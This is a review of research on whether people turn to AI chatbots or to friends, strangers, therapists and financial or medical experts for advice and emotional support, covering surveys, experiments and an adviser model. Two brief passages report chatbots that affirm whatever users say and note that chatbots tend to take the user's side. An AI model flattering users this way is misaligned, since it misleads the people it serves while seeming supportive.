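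Even among companion users in the Elon survey, most would rather talk with friends or family than with AI. Only 11% preferred talking with AI, and 27% valued both similarly. Someone can still prefer talking to her brother even if ChatGPT gives her better advice on a tenancy dispute.

### Who paid for the poll

AI companies benefit if asking a chatbot looks normal and satisfying. They can create that impression without falsifying anything by surveying their own customers, defining "advice" broadly enough to include recipes, and publishing the poll only if the results are flattering.

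Figures from a company's own records have similar weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, and presents this as evidence that people turn to AI when clinics are shut. But a clinic open nine to five on weekdays is closed for 64% of the hours an ordinary person is awake, so nearly as many conversations would fall outside clinic hours if people asked health questions at a steady rate while awake. The figure may well be right, but it is weak evidence of why people ask.

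Some polls are sponsored by organisations that stand to benefit from the publicity. *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend* (Ingham, 2026) reports a poll by thortful, which sells greetings cards and presumably benefits from news coverage of friendship. AdviceUK's members employ the human advisers whom chatbots might replace, and its report argues for more funding for them. Neither poll is necessarily wrong, but Pew and McBain and colleagues recruit at random and publish their methods, so their figures deserve more weight where the results conflict.

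## Given a choice, do people confide in an AI or in another person?

Results are mixed when the other person is a stranger. In one set of three experiments, most people said they would rather tell an AI about a recent emotional experience. In another set of four, people slightly preferred the human. When people can imagine any person they choose, most pick that person over the AI. Few experiments have offered a choice between an AI and one of the participant's own friends, though people often face that choice.

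### An AI or a stranger

Shi and colleagues recruited 1,951 people online for their first three studies. Each participant wrote four or five sentences about a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad. The researchers told them they would have an anonymous text conversation about it, with either an AI or another participant, and asked which they would prefer. In March 2025, 75.5% chose the AI, compared with 69.6% that autumn and 63.2% the following spring.

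The last two studies used the same design and recruited from the same website. Chance alone would produce a drop that large less than one time in a hundred. The researchers had replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but participants chose before talking to either, so the new model is unlikely to have put them off unless its name did. People may have become warier of AI in those six months, or the later sample may have included more people who were already wary of it.

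The question began "If you could choose", and the answer did not affect whom participants talked to, so they lost nothing by picking the wrong partner. But they expected a real conversation within minutes, which makes their answers more concrete than replies to a pollster. The answers therefore fall somewhere between stated and revealed preferences.

### The beliefs behind the choice

Participants also rated both partners on fourteen statements, which the researchers grouped into four beliefs: how much emotional support each would give, how free of judgment the conversation would be, how confidential it would be, and how good the advice would be. On average, people expected more emotional support from the stranger, by 0.79 points on a 7-point scale, but they expected the stranger to be more judgmental, by 1.32 points. They expected the AI to be slightly more confidential and its advice to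 be about as good as the stranger's.

These averages combine two groups who believed quite different things.

| Belief | People who chose the AI | People who chose the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Stranger ahead by 0.10 | Stranger ahead by 2.24 |
| Freedom from judgment | AI ahead by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| Confidentiality | AI ahead by 1.04 | Stranger ahead by 0.97 |
| Quality of advice | AI ahead by 0.63 | Stranger ahead by 1.26 |

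Each group trusted the partner it chose more to keep a secret and to give good advice. Participants may have been partly justifying their decision, since in the first study they chose before rating the partners. But the pattern was the same in the other two studies, where they rated first, so justification after the fact can't be the whole explanation. A general like or dislike of AI could still have influenced all four ratings.

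Shi and colleagues used logistic regression to see which beliefs best separated the two groups. This method estimates how the odds of choosing the human change with one belief while the others stay the same. They measured each belief as a participant's rating of the human minus her rating of the AI. For each one-unit increase in this difference for emotional support, the odds of choosing the human were 3.25 times as high. The odds ratio was 2.25 for being nonjudgmental, 1.40 for advice and 1.36 for confidentiality.

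Suppose a man has a one-in-three chance of choosing the human. Another man who rated the human one unit higher on emotional support, but was otherwise the same, would have a 62% chance. If the one-unit difference were on judgment instead, his chance would be 53%, and if it were on either advice or confidentiality, about 40%.

Emotional support was therefore the best predictor of which partner people chose, yet most chose the one that participants on average thought less supportive. The odds ratios show which people chose the human, but not why they were in the minority. The table explains more, because about two-thirds of participants saw almost no difference in support and a large difference in judgment. In their view, they gave up almost nothing by choosing the AI.

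### Talking to the partner they hadn't chosen

In the second and third studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk by text with an AI or a human for five minutes, regardless of which they had chosen. Participants knew which one they were talking to. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a 7-point scale than those who got a human. They also enjoyed the conversation 1.09 points more and felt more empathy from their partner. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did no better than the human on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. Those who got the AI were about half a point more satisfied, but this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two studies.

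Shi and colleagues used software to score the empathy in the AI's messages and found practically the same level whether or not people had wanted the AI. The two groups presumably read similar replies differently, although an empathy score might not reflect how well a reply suited the person who received it.

People who wanted a human and got one rated the conversation no higher than people who wanted the AI and got a human. This is evidence against the idea that support feels better when it comes from the source people asked for, since getting their choice should have helped here too. A simpler explanation is that people who choose an AI like talking to one. The researchers assigned partners at random, but participants chose which partner they wanted, so the experiments can't separate the effect of choosing from the preferences behind the choice.

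The human listeners were also fairly weak competition, averaging about 15 words a message against the AI's 57. Participants wrote more to the AI too, at 29 words a message against 21 to the human listeners. The researchers excluded conversations with technical faults, dropouts or very short exchanges, which were more common with human listeners than with the AI. This could have biased the comparison, but the results did not change substantially when the researchers included everyone who had talked to a partner.

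Participants found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points. The expectation of being judged, which most distinguished people who favored the AI, was therefore partly mistaken, at least about strangers who had been told to be kind. But people who had chosen a human got less emotional support from the stranger than they had hoped for, while the AI's support exceeded expectations by about a point. People became more inclined to choose the kind of partner they had talked to.

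UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which students either texted a first-year student they didn't know, talked to a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, or wrote a one-sentence daily journal entry. The chatbot reduced negative mood, but texting another student did more to ease loneliness. One of the researchers suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The students didn't choose their partners, and after two weeks the "stranger" may have become more like a friend. Still, a person may choose the AI and enjoy that conversation more, even when texting a stranger would do more to ease her loneliness.

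### Four experiments that leaned towards the human

Wenger and colleagues had people choose many times instead of once. In a typical round, a participant imagined going to tell her father how much she cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. She then chose to draw a comforting reply from either the human deck or the AI deck. The first two experiments had twenty rounds and the third had sixteen. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives.

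| Experiment | Situations | Writers of the human replies | Choices that went to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 adults) | Imagined, all painful | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% |
| 2 (196 students) | Imagined, all painful | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% |
| 3 (195 students) | Imagined, half of them happy | Crisis responders and other skilled writers | 62.1% |
| 4 (148 adults) | Participants' own | Members of an online survey panel | 58.4% |

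The preference for humans is consistent but weak. In the second experiment, 69% of the students picked the human deck more often than the AI deck, 16% did the reverse, and 14% split their choices evenly. If every student had had the same 58% chance of picking the human deck in every round, the split would have been almost identical, at 69%, 18% and 14%. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the students fell into separate groups favouring humans or AI. Nearly everyone drew from both decks, and some may have picked a deck out of curiosity.

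People's choices varied more when the troubles were their own. In the fourth experiment, 48% mostly chose a human, 26% mostly chose the AI, and the rest split their choices evenly between the two.

Participants rated the AI's replies higher than the human ones in all four experiments. The gap in empathy ratings was 0.83 points on a 7-point scale in the second experiment, only 0.18 in the third, which used better human writers, and 0.26 in the fourth. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort, which is strange because writing a reply takes it no effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some people answered as though the AI were a person.

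Participants may have favoured humans because they wanted authenticity or a connection with the writer. The AI did not reliably beat the better human writers on how authentic a reply felt or how connected the reader felt to its writer. The preference doesn't seem to come from finding the humans' replies better or more effortful.

The ratings in the two papers are easier to reconcile than the choices. Wenger and colleagues' participants rated an AI reply only when they had just asked for one, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments, too, the people who rated the AI clearly higher were those who had asked for it.

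In an experiment by the psychologist Perry and colleagues, reported in Nautilus, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human's response. Comfort that arrives two years late is of little use, so these people were probably refusing the AI on principle more than weighing the delay.

### A single reply or a conversation

The review *AI-Generated Empathy* concludes that people still prefer human empathy, even when they rate the AI's higher. This fits Wenger and colleagues' four experiments, in which participants favoured the human, but not Shi and colleagues' first three, in which they favoured the AI. The human was a stranger in both sets of experiments, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

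Shi and colleagues' explanation is that a conversation makes the prospect of being judged more vivid. This fits what people believed, since those who chose the AI expected much more judgment from the stranger. It also fits the first three of Wenger and colleagues' experiments, where the human writers couldn't judge the participants because they knew nothing about them and had written their replies in advance, about imaginary events.

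The fourth experiment is harder to reconcile with fear of judgment. A stranger read about the participant's real life and wrote back, yet participants chose the human 58.4% of the time, about as often as in the first experiment. Having a stranger read about their troubles was evidently not enough to drive most people to the AI. If fear of judgment explains the difference, it must come from dealing with the other person live, perhaps from having to answer their questions or wait while they type. That is plausible, but neither team ran a comparison that changed only the format.

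The two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. Wenger and colleagues offered an "empathetic response", which people tend to think humans are better at giving. Shi and colleagues offered a conversation, and people choosing a conversation partner may give more thought to privacy, advice and embarrassment. Wenger and colleagues' participants could also try the human in one round and the AI in the next, while Shi and colleagues' participants chose once.

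People chose the AI most often in Shi and colleagues' first study, where they made their choice before seeing any questions about judgment and privacy. In the second and third studies, they answered those questions just before choosing. This might have put them off the human, but it can't explain the choices in the first study.

### A stranger or any human at all

In their fourth study, Shi and colleagues asked a broader question of 981 people who were about to start a month of daily ChatGPT use. For "venting/talking about personal issues", participants could tick one or more of these options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference. At the start, 82.1% ticked at least one human option and 25.4% ticked the chatbot.

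The two figures add up to 107.5%, so at least 7.5% of participants ticked both. That is at least about three in ten of those who ticked the chatbot. At most 17.9% would accept a chatbot but no human. A question that forces people to pick one partner can't show how many would accept either.

The different answer format cannot account for the whole reversal. If Shi and colleagues had forced these 981 people to choose, the AI's share would have been at most 43%, even if everyone who ticked the chatbot and everyone who ticked neither a chatbot nor a human had picked the AI. In the other three studies, the AI's share never fell below 63%.

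Shi and colleagues suggest the most likely explanation, which is that people were picturing someone they knew. Few people vent to strangers in person, so the phrase "human, in-person" probably brought a friend or partner to mind. The participants had also signed up for a month of talking to a chatbot, so they were probably keener on chatbots than the average person. Because the sample and the question also differed, only an experiment that replaced "another participant" with "a friend" and changed nothing else would show how much of the difference comes from who the human is.

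### An AI or a friend

The first study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to such an experiment. Some participants rated how much they wanted various kinds of support from a person they had named, and the others rated how much they wanted the same kinds of support from an AI.

Emotional support, meaning understanding and care, showed the largest difference (d = 0.77 in favour of the close other). Esteem support, meaning having one's feelings validated and strengths recognised, showed the second largest (d = 0.64). If a researcher picked one person at random from each group, the one rating a close other would give the higher score for esteem support about 67 times in 100. The difference in certainty about what to do next was smaller (d = 0.29).

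For information, participants showed no clear preference between the AI and the person. With 228 participants, the study could have missed a small preference, up to a d of about 0.3 for the AI or 0.2 for the person.

The study measured what people wanted from each source but did not ask them to choose one. A woman can want understanding from her sister far more than from a chatbot and still confide in the chatbot because it is one in the morning. The ratings may also reflect what people thought they could get, since someone who doubts that a machine can care about her has little reason to rate its care as important.

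In a second study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people talk with either a chatbot that affirmed whatever they said or one that stayed neutral. People rated the affirming chatbot higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), but not on information. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a flattering one can therefore provide more of what people mainly want from those close to them. The study did not test whether it provides as much as a friend would.

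In most surveys, people say they would rather confide in friends or family than in an AI. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 US adults, the great majority said they would turn first to family or friends with a mental health concern. Only 343 put generative AI tools among their top three choices, and 111 included chatbots for mental health support. The Saudi women surveyed for *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions* were also more likely to seek emotional support from close friends and family than from AI. The Elon University poll found that even among people who use AI companions, most would rather talk with friends or family.

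One paper, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found instead that after five days of getting relationship advice from an AI, people felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. But they may still prefer to ask a friend. People often do so even when a chatbot would be easier to ask, because they want that friend's opinion.

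The evidence suggests that people prefer a friend to an AI for emotional support, but almost all of it is self-reported. A better test would have participants name a friend who had agreed to be available, let them choose between the friend and a chatbot, and then have them talk to whichever they chose. Results with strangers are a poor substitute. A stranger's support is worth less because the stranger doesn't know the participant's history and has little reason to care. But people may tell a stranger things they would keep from a friend, because the stranger won't bring the matter up later or mention it to a mutual acquaintance.

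Even that test would leave out people who have no friend to name, or who wouldn't call on one. In the US survey, 236 of the 1,805 respondents, about one in eight, said they would turn to "No one" with a mental health concern. If they confided in a chatbot, it would not be replacing a friend.

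## Do people prefer a chatbot to a doctor, therapist or other expert?

When researchers ask people to compare a chatbot with a human expert, most prefer the expert. But many people use a chatbot anyway, including people who already have a therapist, because they find it much cheaper and easier to reach.

### Therapists

In the US survey *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, half of the 1,805 respondents imagined having a mental health concern and half imagined having suicidal thoughts. They all then rated getting help from a human professional and from AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as "useless" and "useful". Professionals scored higher than AI by 1.72 points on a 7-point scale for the mental health concern (d = 1.20) and by 2.00 points for suicidal thoughts (d = 1.36), both very large differences.

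The exception was the heaviest users, such as those who talked to AI about their mental health every day. For a general concern, they rated AI 5.56 and professionals 5.29, a gap that chance could easily produce among 56 people. For suicidal thoughts, even they rated professionals higher. They rated professionals about as highly as everyone else did, so they seem to have liked AI more rather than therapists less. The survey can't show whether using AI led them to like it or the reverse.

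Many respondents used AI for mental health without counting it as a main source of help. Of the whole sample, 638 said they used it this way at least one day in a typical week. But at most 454 listed general AI tools or mental health chatbots among the three sources they usually turned to, so at least 184 weekly users left AI off their list.

Also, 30% of these respondents had never seen a mental health professional, so they were rating something they had never tried. Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026), in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, surveyed 500 Australians, 82 of whom had discussed their mental health with both AI and a professional. These 82 compared the two on sixteen points. The researchers summarised each comparison as a correlation from −1 (everyone with a preference favours AI) to 1 (everyone with a preference favours the professional).

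The 82 participants preferred AI for cost (−0.87) and ease of access (−0.84), and professionals for accurate information (0.65), the handling of sensitive information (0.63) and emotional support (0.46). They leaned less towards professionals on how understood they felt (0.34), and had no clear preference on how clear and simple the information was. The sample leaves out people who refuse to discuss such things with AI and people who have never managed to see a professional.

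*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (Park, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split among 651 US adults, who rated both sources from 0 to 100.

| Belief or intention | Therapist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gives emotional support | 75 | 53 |
| Tailors help to the person | 73 | 61 |
| Is available when needed | 53 | 83 |
| Is affordable | 51 | 76 |
| May be unreliable | 57 | 63 |
| Would be embarrassing to use | 49 | 29 |
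| "I intend to use" this regularly | 59 | 37 |

According to the paper's abstract, people had similar concerns about the reliability and stigma of therapists and AI, but its detailed results show significant differences on both. A separate sample of 1,155 university students leaned further towards therapists, with an average intention of 56 for therapists and 26 for AI.

The researchers then looked for the beliefs that best predicted each intention, using a form of regression that discards weak predictors. They repeated it on many random parts of the sample and kept the beliefs it selected at least 80% of the time. In the national sample, the best predictor of intending to use AI was believing that it gives emotional support. People one standard deviation higher on that belief scored about 11 points higher on intention. Doubts about AI's reliability predicted scores about 4 points lower,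 and believing that AI is convenient was not a reliable predictor. People who planned to use AI for their mental health were therefore mostly those who thought it did what a therapist does.

Most of this research comes from rich Western countries, so *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a survey of 134 Saudi women, is a useful check. Asked about a serious emotional problem, 63% said they were somewhat or very likely to seek help from a close friend, 57% from family, 53% from a mental health specialist, 47% from AI and 40% from a general practitioner. Only eight more women were likely to go to a specialist than to AI, which is too small a difference to establish which they preferred. The women were also mostly students recruited through social media, who are probably keener on AI than Saudi women in general.

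### If both were free and immediate

Surveys often don't distinguish between the source people would choose if a chatbot and an expert were both free and immediately available, and the one they choose given actual prices and waiting times. The two can differ without contradiction.

Suppose a man's panic attacks have come back. He would pay up to £90 to talk to a therapist tonight and up to £15 to talk to a chatbot, so if both were free and immediate he would choose the therapist. But a session costs £70 and the first appointment is in three weeks, when he expects it to be worth only £45 to him. The session would leave him £25 worse off and a free chatbot would leave him £15 better off, so he opens the chatbot.

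Removing either the wait or most of the cost would be enough to make him choose the therapist. If he could see the therapist tonight for £70, he would be £20 better off. If he had to wait three weeks but the session cost £20, he would be £25 better off. If a pollster asked which he preferred, he would say the therapist, even though his usage log would show that he used the chatbot. He might also use the chatbot tonight and see the therapist later.

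The closest evidence on the first question comes from Franze and colleagues, who asked their 82 participants what they would use "in an ideal world". Just over half (52%) chose both, 27% chose only a professional and 20% chose only AI. In total, 79% wanted a professional and 72% wanted AI, a much smaller gap than the quality ratings would suggest. With so few participants, the true share wanting only AI could be from about 12% to 29%. Some participants explained their choice by saying that AI was free and instantly available, so they had not imagined a world in which professionals were too.

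Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, asked Belgians why they used chatbots for this purpose. Of 276 members of the public, who could give several reasons, 70% mentioned constant availability, 52% felt well supported, 38% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, and 33% said it was free or cheaper than professional help. Among 73 psychology students, 63% mentioned availability and 19% mentioned cost. Availability therefore seems to matter more than price, at least to people who already use chatbots.

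Park and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the idea that expensive therapy drives people to chatbots. The belief that therapy was affordable best predicted whether people intended to see a therapist, but those who thought it unaffordable were not reliably keener on AI. High prices may leave some people with no help. However, the researchers asked about using AI "regularly", which would miss someone who turns to a chatbot only during one bad month.

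Cost is also not always the main obstacle. Among the Saudi women, 65% said professional help was difficult to seek because they preferred to deal with problems alone, 63% because they thought their problem wasn't serious enough, and 43% because of cost. Free therapy would remove only the cost obstacle. A chatbot may suit women who gave the other two reasons better than a therapist would, because they can ask it a question without first deciding that their problem is worth a professional's time.

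Price may also matter outside therapy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), US adults considered 45 everyday and work tasks, and those who expected AI to save them money were more willing to hand a task to it. This is a correlation, and people who like AI may also expect it to save them more.

### Doctors, financial advisers and lawyers

People also tend to favour human experts on physical health and money. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research in which participants strongly preferred advice from human experts, apparently more so in health care than in finance. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it, as opposed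 to people judging it as bystanders.

One field experiment found only a small gap between AI and a human expert. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that researchers offered users of a health app a plan with a personalised step goal. The plan was accepted by 19% of users who were told that AI had suggested it and 22% of those told that a human health expert had. About 10% of the AI group and 13% of the human group went on to meet their goal. Neither group had to pay or wait, so price and delay can't explain the difference. But nobody chose between the two sources, and a step goal is low-stakes. People might be much less willing to let AI decide whether they need surgery.

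The bank customers in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) had more at stake. The researchers approached them in branches of a large German savings bank and gave them money to invest in personal loans. Customers first made their own investment decisions. They then received advice, either from AI alone or from a banker who had seen the AI's advice and had the final say on what to recommend. After that, customers could revise their investments.

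Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. A third group got the same banker-approved advice without being told about the AI, and followed it about as closely as those who knew. Customers therefore seem to have valued the banker's involvement more than the combination of human and machine. The bankers had changed some of the AI's advice, so differences in content could explain part of the gap, although the AI's advice was no worse on average. In a further online experiment, a banker's involvement increased emotional trust, but the researchers found no evidence that people followed the advice because they thought it was better.

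The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that US adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI when a clinician was present, and also when the AI performed better or had official approval. Many would accept AI with an expert involved, like the Australians who wanted both.

*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people found health advice from nurses more credible than advice from AI. But it often mattered more whether the advice matched their intuitions, which are a poor guide to whether advice is correct.

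Surveys of what people do also show human financial advisers ahead of AI. According to InvestmentNews, a survey by the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, found that 5% of respondents used AI for financial guidance, while 63% consulted professionals and 56% consulted friends and family. The Daily Upside's *Roughly 1 in 5 Financial Advice Seekers Are Turning to AI* reports a later survey by Gallup and Edward Jones, an investment firm, in which 18% of US adults who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI. They trusted it much less than human advisers. AI use has probably grown, but the 5% and 18% figures are not directly comparable because the second covers only people who had sought advice. In experiments by So, Sussman and Yang, summarised by MIT Sloan, most people also preferred a human financial adviser, except when the problem was embarrassing.

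The share of people who consult AI about the law is weak evidence of whether they would rather have a lawyer. Some of the UK adults who told AdviceUK they had taken a practical problem to AI might have gone to a solicitor if one had been free. A broader meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, summarised by MIT Sloan (2025), found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and did not feel they needed personal treatment. If that holds for legal help, a tenant might be happy to ask a chatbot what a standard clause means but want a lawyer for a custody dispute, even if the chatbot knew the law better.

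### Facts from AI, recommendations from people

People may also want different things from an AI and a human expert. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people how they would like an adviser to behave in a health scenario and a finance scenario. Participants rejected advisers that restricted their freedom to decide. They preferred to get only information from an AI, but both information and a recommendation from a human expert.

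A patient with a bad knee might therefore want a chatbot to give the success rates of surgery and physiotherapy, but want a surgeon to also recommend one. This may be because the surgeon can examine the knee and has to answer for her recommendation. People may also think less of AI's judgment than of its knowledge. Similarly, many participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* would let AI do much of a task but wanted to approve the result or make the final decision themselves.

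These are stated preferences, and people may not stick to them. Someone who sincerely wants only the facts may still end up asking a chatbot which option to choose. A blog post about the study, *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov as observing that many people use AI systems that make decisions for them. The donated chat histories that Cheng and colleagues analysed may show the same gap, since people tended to understate how often they asked a chatbot what to do.

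### Before, between and after appointments

Many people who use AI for their mental health also see a therapist. Among the Belgian members of the public who answered the question, 42% were in treatment and another 40% had been in the past. One wrote that AI "offers me support between therapy sessions". Another said they got more from it than from years of therapy. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited people partly at lectures and through newspaper articles, which may have attracted people especially interested in therapy. But the link also appears in the US survey, where people currently seeing a professional had about twice the odds of using AI weekly as people who had never seen one, even after the researchers adjusted for symptoms and background.

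It is harder to tell whether AI use leads people to see professionals less. Of the 511 weekly AI users in the US survey who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they had gone less often since starting to use AI, 14% said more often and 57% reported no change.

Among people still in treatment, 26% had increased their visits and 16% had reduced them. Among those no longer in treatment, 35% said they went less and 9% said they went more. Dividing people this way helps to produce the pattern, because anyone who had stopped going altogether was necessarily in the second group, even if they stopped because they felt better, ran out of money or moved house. The survey did not ask them why they stopped, and it had no comparison group who had never used AI, so these figures don't show that AI encourages current patients and discourages former ones.

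The Saudi women who used AI more for mental health information were less inclined to seek professional help (a correlation of −0.45). AI may be replacing professionals, or women who already disliked the idea of seeing one may be turning to AI. The analysis did not control for whether they had seen a professional before or how distressed they were. In the US survey, by contrast, AI users thought as highly of human professionals as non-users did.

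### Advising someone who may also ask a chatbot

A client who consults both a chatbot and a human expert creates a problem for the expert, who may not know what other advice the client has heard. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what a chatbot will recommend but doesn't know whether the client will ask it. In the model, the client's final estimate is a weighted average of her first estimate and whatever advice she gets.

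Suppose a financial adviser thinks a client should put 60% of her savings into shares. The client's own guess is also 60%, but a chatbot would tell her 80%. She averages her own guess with whatever advice she gets, giving each opinion equal weight. If she doesn't ask the chatbot, the adviser should say 60%. If she does ask it, that answer would leave her at about 67%, the average of 60, 60 and 80. The adviser would have to say 40% to bring her back to 60%.

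If there is an even chance that the client will ask the chatbot, the adviser's best choice in the model is to say about 54%, to offset the chatbot's influence. The client then ends up at about 57% if she hasn't asked it and 65% if she has, and neither is the estimate the adviser was aiming for.

Liu and Sinchaisri measure the loss as the average squared distance from the adviser's target. Let p be the chance that the client asks the chatbot, g the gap between the chatbot's advice and the adviser's target, and t the weight the client gives the chatbot divided by the combined weight of the adviser and her own guess. The smallest achievable loss is

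p(1 − p)t² ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × g²

In the example, p is 0.5, t is 0.5 and g is 20, so the loss is about 15.4, or a typical miss of 3.9 percentage points. If the adviser honestly said 60%, the typical miss would be 4.7 points, so she gains less than one point by adjusting her advice. The loss is zero if the client never asks or always asks, because the adviser then knows what to correct for. In this example, it peaks when 60% of such clients ask. The loss also grows as clients trust the chatbot more.

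The researchers tried a simple version of this strategy on 69 people in a forecasting game, run as a university course assignment. Players estimated figures such as the number of applications to a city grant scheme. The game presented the main adviser as the city's AI system, so it did not test whether the strategy works for a human adviser. When players saw advice from both the city's system and a personal AI, they gave about 35% of the weight in their final forecasts to their first guess, 37% to the city's system and 28% to the personal AI.

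Shifting the city's advice to offset the personal AI's error reduced the average final error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no benefit or some harm. The researchers also used the correct answer to calculate the shifted advice, and a real adviser wouldn't know that answer.

With this strategy, a client who never asked a chatbot gets advice that her adviser doesn't believe. If she finds out, she has good reason to stop trusting the adviser. The model leaves out this loss of trust because its clients take every recommendation at face value.

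A human adviser can also ask whether the client has consulted a chatbot and explain why its advice is wrong, an option not included in the model. Clients may not volunteer this themselves. Of the Belgians who were in treatment and using a chatbot for their mental health, 64% had not told their therapist.

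## What makes people reluctant to ask another person?

People often put off asking for help for social reasons. They may fear that the other person will think less of them, feel embarrassed about what they have to reveal, dislike owing a favour, or worry about being a nuisance. These concerns mostly disappear with a chatbot, and when a problem is embarrassing enough, people may choose an AI even though they think a human adviser is more competent. But helpers tend to react better than askers expect, so people who turn to a chatbot are partly avoiding bad reactions that they would not have received.

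### Judgment, embarrassment, debt and nuisance

Suppose the woman with the ring-shaped rash had found it somewhere she would rather not show anyone. She might fear the doctor's judgment, expecting him to think her careless for not checking for ticks. Even if she is sure he won't, and knows she owes him nothing because seeing patients is his job, she might still be embarrassed to undress. If she calls her friend the nurse instead, she may feel that she owes her friend something in return. If it is her third call that month, she may also worry that her friend is getting tired of her.

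Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle other people. Wan and Hwang use the term AI-guided communication for cases where the AI suggests what to do, for example about a quarrel, and the user chooses the words. Participants described all four reasons for reluctance. A car technician, called Jimmy in the study, said that asking people for help made him feel embarrassed, "like I owe them a favor", and that asking AI did not. Leon, who works in operations, said people become impatient if you share too many emotions or keep repeating yourself, but "AI would never get impatient". Others liked that they could discuss sensitive matters without being judged.

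Avoiding the social consequences of asking a person was not the interviewees' only reason for using AI. Kelly already talked to friends about men, but they almost always took her side, and she wanted an outsider's opinion. (A chatbot may not give her one, since chatbots also tend to affirm.) Phoebe turned to AI after other people gave her unsatisfactory answers, so reluctance had not stopped her from asking them. Because Wan and Hwang interviewed only people who had used AI this way, their study shows what the reluctance feels like but not how common it is.

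People also hesitate when asking should be easy. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people each built a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm that fetched some of the pieces. The researchers had hidden the 23rd piece in a cardboard box. Anyone who got stuck could say "need help" and speak to a human assistant outside the room, who couldn't see them. On average, participants waited 2.1 minutes between realising they needed help and asking for it, about 12% of the time they spent on the task. Four waited more than three minutes and two never asked.

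Although the assistant was there to answer questions, 13 of the 20 said afterwards that they had feared bothering someone, and 7 had feared being judged. Some of the delay was presumably time spent looking for the piece. But two participants never finished, and two others handed in a puzzle with a piece missing.

All 20 participants said they would be comfortable asking a robot for help, compared with 8 for a human. These figures deserve caution because participants had only imagined a robot helper, and the researchers got the counts by sorting remarks from interviews. Four participants said that a robot's help would frustrate or stress them. Three worried about disturbing even a robot, so they wanted it to keep working while it helped them.

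### Frivolous spending and medical bills

The best evidence that embarrassment changes whom people ask comes from three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang, described in Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*. Participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI on financial, technological, medical and career problems. Even when the researchers described a human and an AI as about equally competent, most people preferred the human and would pay more for one.

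In the first experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. For some, the cause was beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and for others it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. They then said whether they would rather explain the problem to a human or an AI, and rated how embarrassed they would be. Most chose the human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

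The amount owed did not depend on the cause, so the need for help with the debt itself was much the same in both versions. But the versions may differ in more than embarrassment. Someone who has overspent might want help with budgeting, which people might think an AI handles well, while someone with hospital bills might want an adviser who can negotiate with the hospital.

The second experiment, with 744 people, helps separate the effects of embarrassment and competence because the researchers varied both. They changed how embarrassing the situation was (one embarrassing version involved being caught overstating one's professional qualifications) and how skilled the AI and human advisers appeared, using ratings and descriptions from independent experts. People chose the AI if the situation was embarrassing enough or if the AI seemed competent enough.

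These participants were imagining their problems, and people may misjudge how embarrassed they would be. In the third experiment, participants told either a human or an AI about a real financial or technical problem that embarrassed them. The researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Two independent reviewers scored how directly participants admitted the cause, how much detail they gave and whether they justified their behaviour. Participants justified their behaviour to a human 33% of the time and to an AI 15% of the time.

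A justification is a useful sign that someone fears being judged, because it seldom helps to solve the problem. A man who has downloaded malware from an adult website needs to say which site and when, but not that he was going through a divorce. However, if he expects a human to understand the divorce better than an AI would, he may be seeking sympathy as much as defending himself.

Sussman and Yang conclude that people weigh how much more competent the human seems against how much more they expect the human to judge them. This comparison was a better predictor of whether people would disclose their problem than either belief alone. Their conclusion also fits Shi and colleagues' finding that expected judgment was among the best predictors of whether people chose an AI or a stranger.

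### A model of the choice

The decision can be written as a sum. For each source, add what the answer is likely to be worth to the value of the contact itself, then subtract the costs:

net value = expected value of the answer + value of contact − price − time − social cost

A person chooses the source with the highest net value. The value of contact includes the pleasure a graduate student in the OCLC survey took in asking a friend something he could have looked up. Many people who would prefer a therapist use a chatbot because of price and time.

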